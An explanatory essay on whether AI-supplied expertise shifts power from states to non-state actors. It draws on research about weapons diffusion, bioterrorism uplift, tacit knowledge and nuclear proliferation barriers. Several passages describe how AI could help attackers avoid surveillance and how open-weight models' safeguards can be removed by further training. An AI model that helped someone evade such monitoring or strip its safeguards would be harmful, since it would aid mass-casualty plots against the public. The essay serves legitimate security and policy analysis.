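# Cheaper expertise through AI and the balance of power between states and non-state actors

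## What has given states the advantage over other actors?

For most of modern history, states have had far more capacity than anyone else to cause large-scale harm. A major cyberattack, a nuclear weapon or a war fleet requires skilled people as well as equipment, materials and somewhere to work, and few organisations other than governments could pay for all of these at once. Artificial intelligence (AI) now supplies some of the skill at low cost. Whether this shifts power away from states, and to whom, depends partly on what gave states their advantage.

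A state is a government, including its army, police and intelligence services, together with the territory and population it rules. A non-state actor is any person or organisation that is neither a government nor directed by one, such as a lone hacker, an armed group, a charity or a multinational company. An armed group that takes a foreign government's money but makes its own decisions is still a non-state actor. Non-state actors are not necessarily weak, since some companies are richer than many governments.

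Expertise means the trained human skill and judgement that a task needs. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Capital means money and what it buys, including equipment, facilities, materials and computing power. Expertise and capital have tended to go together, because capital-rich states and firms can hire experts and keep them on a project for years. States have an unusually steady supply of money, partly because of war. The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war". A roundtable on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, interprets this as meaning that the need to fight wars drove European states to develop their economies and build strong institutions.

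An advisory AI system supplies information, plans, designs or code, and leaves the physical work to people. An AI agent carries out a series of actions on a computer by itself. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot later withdraw it or watch how people use it. Uplift is how much better a person or group does with AI than with the other help available to them. Even an alarming answer from a chatbot provides no uplift if a search engine would have supplied the same information just as quickly.

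### Damage, coercion and control

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had also served in the US government, defined power as the ability to affect others to get what one wants, whether by threats, by payment or by attraction. Nye gave this definition in a talk that Goldsmith (2011), in *The Future of Power*, introduced. It is a broad definition, and for comparing states with other actors it helps to separate three abilities:

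- The power to damage or disrupt is the ability to kill people, destroy things or stop a service from working.
- The power to deter or coerce is the ability to change what an opponent does, through a threat the opponent believes.
- The power to hold territory and govern is the ability to keep rivals out of a place and to tax, police and supply the people who live there.

An actor can have the power to damage without the other two. Suicide bombing is a well-studied example. According to *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), a talk by the political scientist Michael Horowitz for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), suicide attacks made up 3 percent of terrorist incidents between 1980 and 2003 but 48 percent of the casualties, excluding the September 11 attacks. Yet in his later review of the research, *The Rise and Spread of Suicide Bombing* (2015), Horowitz found it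 unclear whether these campaigns make groups any more likely to achieve their goals. States can also do great damage without achieving their goals. Japan's kamikaze pilots sank between 34 and 70 ships at the end of the Second World War and killed thousands of Allied sailors and soldiers. But Japan lost almost 5,000 pilots in the attacks, according to the FPRI talk, and most military historians do not consider the effort a success.

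Governing is harder still, and non-state actors that manage it have often had a state's support. Horowitz recounts in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* that when Hezbollah formed in Lebanon in 1982, its members took over a Lebanese army fortress and the land around it, alongside more than a thousand Revolutionary Guards sent by Iran. Evidence that AI helps a group do damage therefore does not show that the group can coerce a government, let alone replace it.

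### Power transition and power diffusion

In *Understanding twenty first Century Power Shifts*, Nye (2011) distinguished two kinds of power shift. He used "power transition" for the movement of power from one state to another, with the rise of Asia as the current example, and "power diffusion" for the movement of power from governments to non-governmental actors, in East and West alike. Both can happen at once, since China could gain on the United States while both countries lose power to hackers, companies and armed groups.

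Nye attributed the diffusion of power to the falling price of information technology. Computing became a thousand times cheaper between 1970 and 2000. Nye calculated that a car would have cost five euros if car prices had fallen as fast. A fall of that size lowers what economists call barriers to entry. The equivalent for a single outcome is the entry threshold, which is the least an actor must spend or possess to achieve it. In 1970 a person could talk to Moscow, New York and Johannesburg at the same moment, but it was so expensive that few besides governments and large corporations could do it. By 2011 it cost almost nothing. In the talk that Goldsmith introduced, Nye gave another example from working at the State Department in the 1970s. The ability to photograph any spot on earth at one-metre resolution was a deep secret that cost billions of dollars, and only the Americans and the Soviets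 had it. Google Earth later offered such pictures to anyone for free.

*Cyber Power* (Nye, 2010) argues that the largest powers are unlikely to dominate cyberspace as they have dominated the sea and the air, but that the diffusion of power "does not mean equality of power". Governments remain the strongest actors, though they now operate alongside many more small ones, from Oxfam to al-Qaeda.

Google Earth gave everybody satellite pictures, but not the satellites, or the aircraft and missiles that a government could send to the places shown. This limit matters for AI because when one input to a task becomes nearly free, the actors who gain most are those who already had the other inputs, or who wanted something for which that input was enough. Nye's account explains why more actors can take part in world politics. It explains much less about how much each of them can achieve, which requires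 looking at the other inputs.

### Money and organisation

The best-known theory of this kind is adoption-capacity theory, which Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Horowitz argued that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money requirement, or "financial intensity", depends mainly on the unit cost of the hardware. It is lower where the technology also has civilian uses, because the military buyer does not bear the whole cost of development. "Organisational capital" is a group's capacity to change its doctrine, training and recruitment. It is hard to observe, so Horowitz used three indicators: how broadly an organisation defines its task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is. On this view, older organisations have more layers of people who can block a change, and more careers that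 depend on the old methods.

The theory also covers who benefits from innovations. In a 2010 interview, CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A*, Horowitz said that expensive innovations "tend to help the rich get richer", while those that need deep organisational change can hurt established powers, whose routines hold them back as nimbler rivals move ahead. His example was Germany's armoured breakthrough against France in 1940.

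The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* sorts the book's four main cases like this:

| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low |
| Battleships | Medium | Medium |
| Suicide attacks | Low | High |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of capital as a barrier. Even a crude weapon gives its owner enormous power, and a state does not have to rebuild its armed forces to use one, but nuclear weapons are expensive. According to the account of Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, this expense has widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. The cost has changed over time, however. Horowitz expected it to fall as information spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience, and a state can also spread the spending over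 many years. Part of what looked like a capital barrier was therefore a shortage of trained people, and that shortage has eased.

Even for nuclear weapons, money alone does not determine which states build them. Many states that could have built a bomb chose an alliance with the United States instead. North Korea built one despite being one of the poorest countries in the world. The Yale Review of International Studies criticizes Horowitz's theory more generally for focusing on capacity and leaving out how badly an actor wants a weapon, since a state that wants one badly enough may find the money.

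Carriers are harder to adopt, because a navy must not only buy the ship but also learn to launch and recover aircraft at sea, protect the ship with escorts and plan campaigns around the whole group. Horowitz told CNAS that these practices spread to only a very small number of countries. Most others looked for a way to counter the carrier, and Strategic Studies Quarterly names submarines and anti-ship missiles as the usual choice. The number of adopters depends on what counts as a carrier force. The Yale Review of International Studies objects that Horowitz seems to count only supercarriers with their escorts, which would leave out France's smaller *Charles de Gaulle*. A broader definition adds several navies, all of which belong to states.

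However, high cost does not always protect the leading state. The dreadnought, the all-big-gun battleship of the early twentieth century, was expensive, but it also made existing fleets obsolete. Germany had fewer older ships to abandon than Britain did, so it gained ground.

### Why so few groups used a cheap weapon

Unlike nuclear weapons, suicide attacks are affordable for almost any armed group, since the materials are usually estimated to cost about $150. Even so, Kalyvas and Sanchez Cuenca (2016) cite a count of only 113 suicide bombings among 7,053 terrorist incidents, and note that many very violent organisations never used the tactic. The Armed Islamic Group in Algeria carried out dozens of massacres but used it only once.

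Horowitz argues that the main difficulty of suicide bombing is organisational. Armed groups usually teach their members to escape and to withstand interrogation, which doesn't help with suicide attacks. A group that adopts them has to recruit differently, persuade people to accept certain death, and replace those it loses, some of whom may be its most experienced members. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland had training manuals and something close to a civil service, but keeping its volunteers alive was part of its purpose. In Fatah, the main Palestinian faction, prestige went to people who had made their names with hijackings and remote attacks. Fatah took up suicide bombing only in the uprising that began in 2000, years after its younger rival Hamas.

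Al-Qaeda had no such habits to break, and it had money, weapons and committed members, but it lacked the know-how. Before the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa, Osama bin Laden sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, despite deep religious differences between the two groups. Horowitz treats this as a transfer of tacit knowledge from people who had carried out such attacks before.

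Horowitz tested the theory on the 233 groups in a database of 823 terrorist groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. A statistical model related each group's age to whether it had ever used suicide attacks. Among religiously motivated groups, the estimated probability was 50 to 60 percent in the first five years, 27 percent by year fifteen and 15 percent by year twenty-two. For other groups, it never exceeded 7.5 percent, and age made no significant difference.

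Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, reanalysed the case and concluded that it does not support the theory. Their most damaging criticism is that Horowitz measured each group's age from its founding to 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year therefore has an "age" of 23. The variable records only when a group formed, so a group in its "first five years" is simply one that formed after 2000. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, point out that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic formed after September 11, 2001. We cannot tell from the data whether these groups were more flexible than older ones or formed because people wanted to fight in this way.

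The Gillis also object that Horowitz assumed every group was equally interested in suicide attacks, and so treated any group that did not use them as unable to. They argue instead that groups turn to suicide attacks when they face armies too strong for ordinary methods. They measured this strength by the number of government armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers, and found that groups facing more mechanised armies were more likely to adopt suicide attacks. When they included this measure, Horowitz's age variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models.

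Horowitz replied on H-Diplo/ISSF in January 2015 that the prediction had always been about whether a group formed before or after the tactic first appeared in 1981, so the founding date was the right thing to measure. Horowitz also doubted the Gillis' alternative, because suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as bases and police stations, and a count of armoured vehicles does not show how well a government guards those. The vehicle data also stop in 2001, before the busiest decade of suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli conceded that the measure was imperfect, but answered that about 77 percent of suicide attacks hit security or political targets, which are usually well defended, and that Horowitz had still not separated groups that could not adopt the tactic from groups that did not want to.

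The Gillis have the stronger statistical argument. A group's founding date is a poor measure of its rigidity, and Horowitz's defence of that measure shifts the theory from how a group works internally to when it existed. The Gillis' own explanation is less secure, because it assumes that armies with more armour also guard their buildings better, and they had no data to check this. They also don't dismiss organisation in general, and have argued elsewhere that it slows the spread of drones. Neither side disputes that 192 of the 233 groups never used a weapon that nearly all of them could afford. Whether those groups were unable or unwilling to use it, the price of the materials did not stop them.

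Expertise falls into both of Horowitz's categories. In a nuclear programme it is part of the financial cost, which falls as trained scientists become easier to find. For al-Qaeda in the 1990s it was something that money had not supplied and that the group had to get from people with experience. An AI system that gives competent technical advice for a few dollars a month could greatly reduce what a nuclear programme spends on expertise, and might somewhat reduce a group's need for experienced people. It would not by itself produce enriched uranium, a trained crew or a person willing to die. This leaves the question of how the balance between states and non-state actors would change if expertise became cheap and the other inputs did not.

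## Why would cheaper expertise weaken that advantage?

The case that cheap expertise weakens states combines several claims, and the writers who make it tend to defend only some of them. In full, it goes like this:

1. Many non-state actors have been unable to cause large-scale harm because they lacked the expertise.
2. AI supplies much of that expertise at a low price to almost anyone.
3. Some of these actors can get hold of everything else the task requires.
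4. Some of those who become able to cause the harm also want to.
5. Defenders do not gain enough from the same AI to cancel out the effect.

The conclusion that more non-state actors can do serious damage depends on all five being true. It covers only damage, not coercing or replacing governments.

### Open and closed technologies

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism at American University, makes the historical version of the argument in her 2019 book *Power to the People*. Her summary of the book, *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, contrasts closed and open technological revolutions. In a closed revolution, scientific or military elites can keep a technology to themselves because it needs a lot of capital, is hard to develop and is kept officially secret. Her examples are nuclear weapons and radar. In an open revolution, private individuals can buy the technology, adapt it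 and invent new uses for it. Cronin dates the present open revolution to around 1993, when the US government deliberately shared technologies it had paid to develop, including the network that became the internet.

Dynamite is one of Cronin's two main historical cases. Alfred Nobel wanted an industrial explosive that was safer and more powerful than those already on sale. In *ISSF Roundtable XII-14*, a set of reviews of Cronin's book by Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), Boyd Brown recounts that armies found dynamite too unstable for long-range artillery, but revolutionaries in Russia, Ireland and elsewhere made small bombs with it. As many as 125 varieties appeared, and governments hesitated to restrict a product that railways and mines relied on.

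Cronin expects a technology to spread in this way when it is accessible, cheap and simple to use. The simpler it is, the less expertise its user needs. A stable explosive takes less skill to handle than nitroglycerine, and a chatbot that explains a procedure similarly reduces the training its user needs.

Her other case, the Kalashnikov rifle, shows that a state can delay this process but may also start it. The Soviet Union adopted the rifle in 1948 and kept it from its allies during the Korean War. Later it used the rifle almost as a currency, and countries from Egypt to China began producing it. Cronin cites figures showing that rebels won 34.9 percent of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55 percent after 1950. She warns that the rifle is not the only reason. In the same decades, the European empires ended and two superpowers were willing to arm each other's enemies,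 so it is hard to tell from the figures how much the rifle contributed.

Cronin concludes that individuals or small groups can now mobilise people, project power over a distance and integrate complex systems, all of which once took a national army. But they can do so only on a small scale. One of her examples is a group of University of Virginia students who printed a drone and steered it with an Android phone, in about thirty hours and for less than $2,500. The drone could fly beyond its operator's sight, but it could carry only a small load.

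Deborah Avant, another reviewer, objected that Cronin overlooked what new technology does for abusive governments. She added that low cost and ease of use help climate activists and people who build apps to contain COVID-19, as well as terrorists. Cronin replied that her book was meant to examine how non-state actors innovate differently from states, not mainly to assess state action. This is a fair defence of the book, but Avant's point still matters for the balance of power. A history of how dynamite helped anarchists cannot show that governments lost relative power unless it also counts what governments gained in the same years.

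The reviewer Jennifer Spindel noted that Nobel collected no information about who used his dynamite, whereas drones made by the Chinese company DJI sent location data to the company whenever someone launched them. A company that hosts an AI model can likewise watch for dangerous requests and refuse them, but the developer of an open-weight model generally can't monitor people who run it on their own computers.

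### From cheap AI to cheap expertise

The political scientist Sarah Kreps (2021) applied similar reasoning to AI in *Democratizing Harm*, a report for the Brookings Institution. She argued that AI takes less capital than missiles or military bases and less specialised science than nuclear weapons. Civilian companies also pay for much of its development. By her figures, autonomous vehicles alone had attracted about $7.7 billion of investment, while forecasters expected the US defence sector to spend $4 billion on all its AI research and development in 2020. Horowitz's theory would predict that such a technology spreads rapidly, since military buyers do not bear the whole cost. Kreps concluded that AI lets non-state actors overcome their disadvantages in resources and expertise.

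Kreps wrote a year before ChatGPT was released, and most of her examples are of AI as a component, such as software that picks out a drone's target or searches networks for weaknesses. A cheap component does not make the whole weapon cheap, because a group that gets targeting software for free still has to buy the drone and the explosive and find someone to put them together.

More recent versions of the argument are about AI replacing specialists. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claimed that AI would let terrorists carry out large-scale attacks that previously only states could manage. One of their examples is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. They argued that only states or highly skilled operatives could mount such an operation, but that AI programs could search continuously for weaknesses, adapt to defences and attack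 many targets at once, with much less need for human specialists. In biology, they expected AI to give step-by-step guidance on designing a pathogen, finding the materials and spreading it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also give the fullest defence of the claim that attackers gain more than defenders. Power grids and water systems often run software that goes without security fixes for years, because the operators cannot interrupt the service or the developer has gone out of business. Defenders have to fix every weakness, since an attacker needs to find only one. In biology, a cure takes longer to develop than the pathogen takes to spread. But they accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient, so their claim applies better to infrastructure and disease than to computing in general. Another of their arguments favours states. They expect AI agents to turn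 capital into labour, so that a nation's power comes to depend on how many advanced chips it has, and terrorists have very few.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, broke the mechanism down further. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, start from the observation that societies already prevent most deliberate mass harm. Police and intelligence services stop some attacks before they happen, and the threat of prison makes others unattractive. The paper lists four ways in which very capable AI could upset this:

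- It could give its users weapons expertise and "a large workforce", which would greatly expand the pool of people able to cause severe harm.
- It could help attackers avoid surveillance, although it may help the authorities too.
- It could change faster than laws, norms and safeguards can adapt.
- It could automate actions in the world, so that an attacker depends less on other people.

The workforce matters because expertise is limited by the hours people can work as well as by what they know. Spindel mentions an Islamic State recruiter who reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on Skype with a young woman. No group has enough human recruiters to do that for thousands of people, but an AI system could hold thousands of such conversations at once.

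Depending on other people is also risky for a plotter, because anyone asked for help may refuse, talk or turn out to be an informant. A plotter who can ask a machine avoids this risk, provided nobody at the company running the machine is watching. Shah and colleagues were describing future systems. In April 2025 they thought existing models did not yet add meaningfully to a bad actor's ability to cause severe harm. They also said the increase in risk depends on AI helping attackers substantially more than defenders, which they did not assume would always be the case.

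### How much cheaper does the outcome become?

None of these writers estimates how much a fall in the price of expertise would change the cost of an attack. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that expertise makes up a share *s* of an outcome's cost, and that AI makes expertise *f* times cheaper while everything else costs the same. The new cost, as a fraction of the old one, is:

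(1 − *s*) + *s*/*f*

The new cost is the spending on equipment, materials and everything else that AI does not make cheaper, plus the reduced bill for expertise. If expertise falls to a tenth of its old price and was 80 percent of the original cost, the new cost is 0.2 + 0.08, or 0.28 of the original. If expertise was only 20 percent, the new cost is 0.8 + 0.02, or 0.82.

The cost never falls below 1 − *s*, however cheap expertise becomes, so better AI brings diminishing returns. If expertise became a hundred times cheaper instead of ten, the two costs would fall only from 0.28 to 0.21 and from 0.82 to 0.80. The same formula is known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a program will run when they speed up only part of it.

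The simplest assumption is that the number of actors who can pay is inversely proportional to the cost, so halving the cost doubles the number.

| Expertise as a share of the cost | New cost if expertise is 10 times cheaper | Actors who can pay | New cost if expertise is free | Actors who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.28 | 3.6 times as many | 0.20 | 5 times as many |
| 50 percent | 0.55 | 1.8 times as many | 0.50 | 2 times as many |
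| 20 percent | 0.82 | 1.2 times as many | 0.80 | 1.25 times as many |

These figures are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon. The inverse relationship is also an assumption. If halving the cost quadrupled the number of actors instead, a tenfold fall in the price of expertise would multiply the number by about 13 in the 80 percent case and by 1.5 in the 20 percent case. Under either assumption, the effect depends heavily on the share of the cost that goes on expertise, so an argument about nuclear weapons may not apply to computer crime.

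Under the model, the newcomers would be actors who could almost afford the outcome before. If the price of a weapons programme falls from $1 billion to $280 million, most of the newcomers will be smaller states and large companies, since very few armed groups have that much to spend. If the price of a type of fraud falls from $10,000 to $2,800, they will be individuals and small gangs. The percentage saving is the same, but in the weapons case much of the power moves from one set of states to another, which in Nye's terms is closer to transition than to diffusion.

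Real projects would depart from the formula in both directions. Good advice can prevent failed experiments and so reduce spending on materials too. But a novice who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one may waste money on mistakes an expert would have caught, which makes the true value of *f* smaller than the subscription price suggests. Actors who could already afford the outcome also save money, so having more entrants does not by itself mean the leaders have lost their lead.

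The formula's most serious limitation is that it gives every input a price, when most actors cannot buy some essential inputs at any price. Cheaper expertise does not help an actor that lacks one of these inputs. For example, free expertise in nuclear physics is of no use to a group that cannot get enriched uranium.

### Ability and motive

A person who is able to cause a catastrophe will not necessarily want to. The best-known argument about how cheap expertise affects this link between ability and motive is in Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and had been warning for years that AI might help people develop biological or chemical weapons (Fortune, 2026).

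In the essay, Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who appear suddenly. They follow instructions, so terrorists could use them as mercenaries. These people represent AI systems, which by his definition can do anything a human can do through a computer but have no bodies.

Mass destruction takes both ability and motive, and Amodei argues that these rarely occur in the same person. Becoming a virologist takes discipline and many years of study, and usually leads to a career worth protecting. People who want to kill strangers at random seldom complete that training, but AI would let them gain the ability without it. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, Amodei describes a "disturbed loner" rising to the level of a virologist with a PhD.

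An example with invented numbers shows why the filter matters. Suppose that in a population of 10 million, 10,000 people know how to make a dangerous pathogen and 100 people would like to use one. If those 100 were as likely as anyone else to have the knowledge, we would expect 0.1 people to have both the knowledge and the motive. If the filter makes them one-tenth as likely to have it, the figure is 0.01. Now suppose that AI gives the knowledge to ten of the 100. That is a hundredfold increase without the filter and a thousandfold increase with it, so the better the filter worked in the past, the larger the proportional increase when people can bypass it. The ten would still need a laboratory and materials.

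The main evidence against worrying too much is that such attacks have been rare. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences. Many more people have advanced biological skills than 25 years ago, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that people with the skills to use a biological weapon do not necessarily want to.

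This record fits two explanations. One is that almost nobody, trained or untrained, wants to start an epidemic, in which case cheaper expertise would change little. The other, which is Amodei's point, is that the people who want to are mostly untrained, in which case it could change a lot. We can't tell which is right from the number of attacks by trained biologists, because that number doesn't measure what untrained people would do if they could. We would need evidence of what untrained people want, such as failed plots and the statements of violent groups.

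The filter argument applies best to individuals, because an organised group can recruit a skilled member or, as al-Qaeda did with Hezbollah, send people to learn from others. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) note that groups with close ties to a local population also have a reason for restraint, because they depend on that population for recruits, resources and legitimacy, which catastrophic violence would put at risk. Cheaper expertise would not remove this restraint, which lone attackers lack because they have no such supporters to lose.

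AI companies can replace the old filter with their own. Shah and colleagues recommend training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring their use and limiting the most dangerous abilities to vetted users. But anyone who has a model's parameters can often remove its safeguards with a little further training. The new filter therefore depends on companies keeping the parameters of dangerous models secret.

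The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, sharply criticised much of Amodei's essay but agreed that terrorists' use of AI would be "a real problem". He objected that Amodei writes as if progress would mostly stop once AI reached the genius level Amodei imagines. Mowshowitz expects such systems to solve robotics quickly and then invent other technologies. If so, AI would soon do more than give advice, and the costs that advice alone doesn't reduce would start to fall too.

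### Attempts, successes and severity

Cheap expertise can increase harm in more than one way, and it helps to keep these apart. Kempkey and colleagues do this in a study of how smaller wars, including civil and proxy wars, affect the risk of catastrophic terrorism. They use a standard formula from risk assessment:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try to carry out a catastrophic attack. The success rate is the chance that an attempt works, and severity is how much harm a successful attack does. Expected harm is the product of the three, so modest increases in more than one of them can raise it a lot. If attempts doubled and the success rate rose by half, expected harm would triple even if severity stayed the same. But if a missing material kept the success rate at zero, expected harm would stay at zero no matter how many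 attempts were made.

Lower costs and the loss of the training filter mainly raise the attempt rate, because more people are able to try. Better advice mainly raises the success rate. Kempkey and colleagues explain why AI might raise it more than the bomb-making manuals that have circulated for decades. A manual cannot answer a follow-up question, suggest a local substitute for a material or work out why something failed. A human mentor can, but every conversation with one gives the authorities a chance to find out. An AI system can adapt its advice as a mentor would, while the user keeps the secrecy of working alone.

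They rated the effect of AI-assisted planning with the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use. On that scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 percent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50 percent, and "likely or probable" 55 to 75 percent.

| Will AI-assisted planning increase it? | In the near term | As AI agents improve |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | Realistic possibility | Likely or probable |
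| Success rate | Realistic possibility | Likely or probable |
| Severity | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |

The ratings are higher in the second column because agents can do some of the work themselves. AI agents have already designed ways of making chemicals and run the experiments on robotic lab equipment. Kempkey and colleagues rate severity lower because agents cannot yet get past chemical suppliers' checks on purchases or place a device inside a guarded building.

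They have moderate confidence in these judgements because plots involving AI have been documented but the forecasts about agents go beyond any existing evidence. They also assume that non-state actors get access to sufficiently capable AI. The ratings give the chance that each quantity will rise at all, not how far, so a 1 percent increase in attempts would count as much as a tenfold one. The table therefore supports the direction of the argument but does not show that the effect is large.

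GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to estimate the size of one such effect. It converts AI models' test results into an estimate of deaths per year from epidemics started by lone attackers, and compares the author's estimate with those of six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. GovAI presents the exercise as a demonstration of a method that still needs better evidence.

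Kempkey and colleagues also expect the spread of skills from war zones to raise the success rate of catastrophic attacks, because war teaches tacit knowledge, such as how to use a weapon while an opponent is trying to stop you. They rate this likely or probable in the near term and highly likely as AI advances, again with moderate confidence. So far, fighters have passed on human skills this way, not AI capabilities. Written instructions have had much less effect. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without producing a surge in sophisticated attacks, which Kempkey and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of getting materials, building a device and using it without being caught.

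## What can expert advice not supply?

People who doubt that AI will shift much power can accept that it may teach far better than any manual. Even if an AI system answered every technical question correctly and for free, its users would still have to find everything else their project needs, and many groups cannot buy some of those things at any price.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI systems can write laboratory instructions and help to fix failed experiments, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It also found substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real-world risk of biological and chemical weapons, because the practical barriers to making them remain.

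### Five inputs that advice leaves out

The practical barriers fall under five headings: specialised equipment, controlled materials, tacit knowledge, repeated physical testing, and an organisation that can work undetected.

An adviser can name the equipment a project needs and explain how to run it, but someone still has to build or buy it, find a place for it and keep it working. Even a buyer with plenty of money can struggle to use the equipment once it arrives. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article, the social scientists MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Iraq bought key equipment for its nuclear programme and then needed time to develop the skill to operate it. When Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, it had still not solved the problems of producing fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a nuclear weapon needs. Good advice might have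 shortened the delay, but only because Iraq had machines to practise on.

Controlled materials are hard to get because governments guard them or suppliers sell them only to customers they have checked. Knowing exactly which material a project needs doesn't help a group get it. A group can sometimes try to make the material instead, but that takes more equipment and often other controlled materials.

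Tacit knowledge is harder to define. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, observed that "we can know more than we can tell", which applies to laboratory work as well as to riding a bicycle. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, yet physicists elsewhere often could not build one until someone from Berkeley helped them. An AI adviser that communicates in words has a similar limitation. Unlike a paper, it can answer questions, but a novice may not know which details of a failed experiment to report.

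Tacit knowledge can become less of a barrier over time, because manufacturers build skill into equipment. The polymerase chain reaction, a standard method of copying DNA, once worked only in laboratories with a technician who had "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. Dennis therefore calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A project without this knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer.

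Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who succeeded at complex chemical work. His success shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire the skill, but not how many others would fail. Written procedures also seem to take people further in chemistry than in work with living organisms. Laboratory trials with novices can settle more of the dispute over tacit knowledge than individual cases can.

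Physical testing is necessary because designs that ought to work often don't. Each test takes time and materials, and someone may notice it. Simulation reduces the number of tests but has not replaced them. American weapons designers have some of the world's most advanced simulation software, and by Dennis's account 10 to 30 percent of US nuclear tests checked whether that software predicted explosions accurately. The designers were often happy with a result within 25 percent of the prediction. Some projects can skip testing, however. The United States dropped one of its first two bomb designs on Hiroshima without having tested it.

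Finally, someone has to do all this work without the authorities stopping it. Large technical projects tend to need more people than their planners expect. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague against joining Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, because the job would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. AI can take over some of the desk work, but people still have to do the construction, machining, transport and guarding, and every worker and delivery gives the police another chance to discover the project.

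Secrecy matters much more to non-state actors than to states. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that US intelligence followed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme in reasonable detail, even though the programme was relatively small and covert. South Africa still built its bombs, because its own police were not going to stop it. If an armed group attracts the same attention, the police may shut down its workshop the next day.

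### Designing a nuclear weapon and making one

Nuclear weapons show the difference between knowledge and the other inputs unusually well, because the US government once tested how far public knowledge could take someone. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment. It asked young physicists with new doctorates and no background in the field to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Three people took part and finished in about three years.

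According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, the physicists in the experiment did not learn whether their design would have worked until they had toured the country briefing officials about it. A Livermore weapons designer then told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

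Two features of the experiment make the task look easier than it was. The participants were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, doubted that any three physicists would have succeeded. They also had unusual help with testing. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that when they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and experienced bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. A good library and an expert who reports how each test turned out are roughly what a very good AI adviser might offer.

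The designers did not have any plutonium. An appendix to the laboratory's report called plutonium production the major expense of such a weapon. It estimated that the plants would cost about $60 million to build and around $10 million a year to run, in the dollars of the time, and would need several hundred staff. That is about a hundred times as much labour every year as the whole design, which took three person-years. Running the plants also takes expertise, but of the kind held by a large workforce with a reactor. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 8* (2012) adds that a real project would also have to make the parts and assemble them without killing anyone, and that designing a bomb on paper is nothing compared with all this.

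Nuclear terrorism has continued to depend on states mainly because nuclear weapons require fissile material. Governments control almost all of the world's nuclear weapons, materials and expertise. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study that the US Congress requested, concluded that terrorists could carry out a nuclear attack only if a state helped them or if a state and its controls failed. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material from industrial or commercial sources, would be easier to make. The National Academies therefore considered a dirty bomb attack more likely, but judged the risk to lives far lower.

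It is less certain how much the need for tacit knowledge adds to the difficulty. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. With Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. British scientists also took longer than the Americans, although some of them had worked on the original. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use this history to argue that if every designer retired without training a successor, the world would in an important sense have "uninvented" the bomb.

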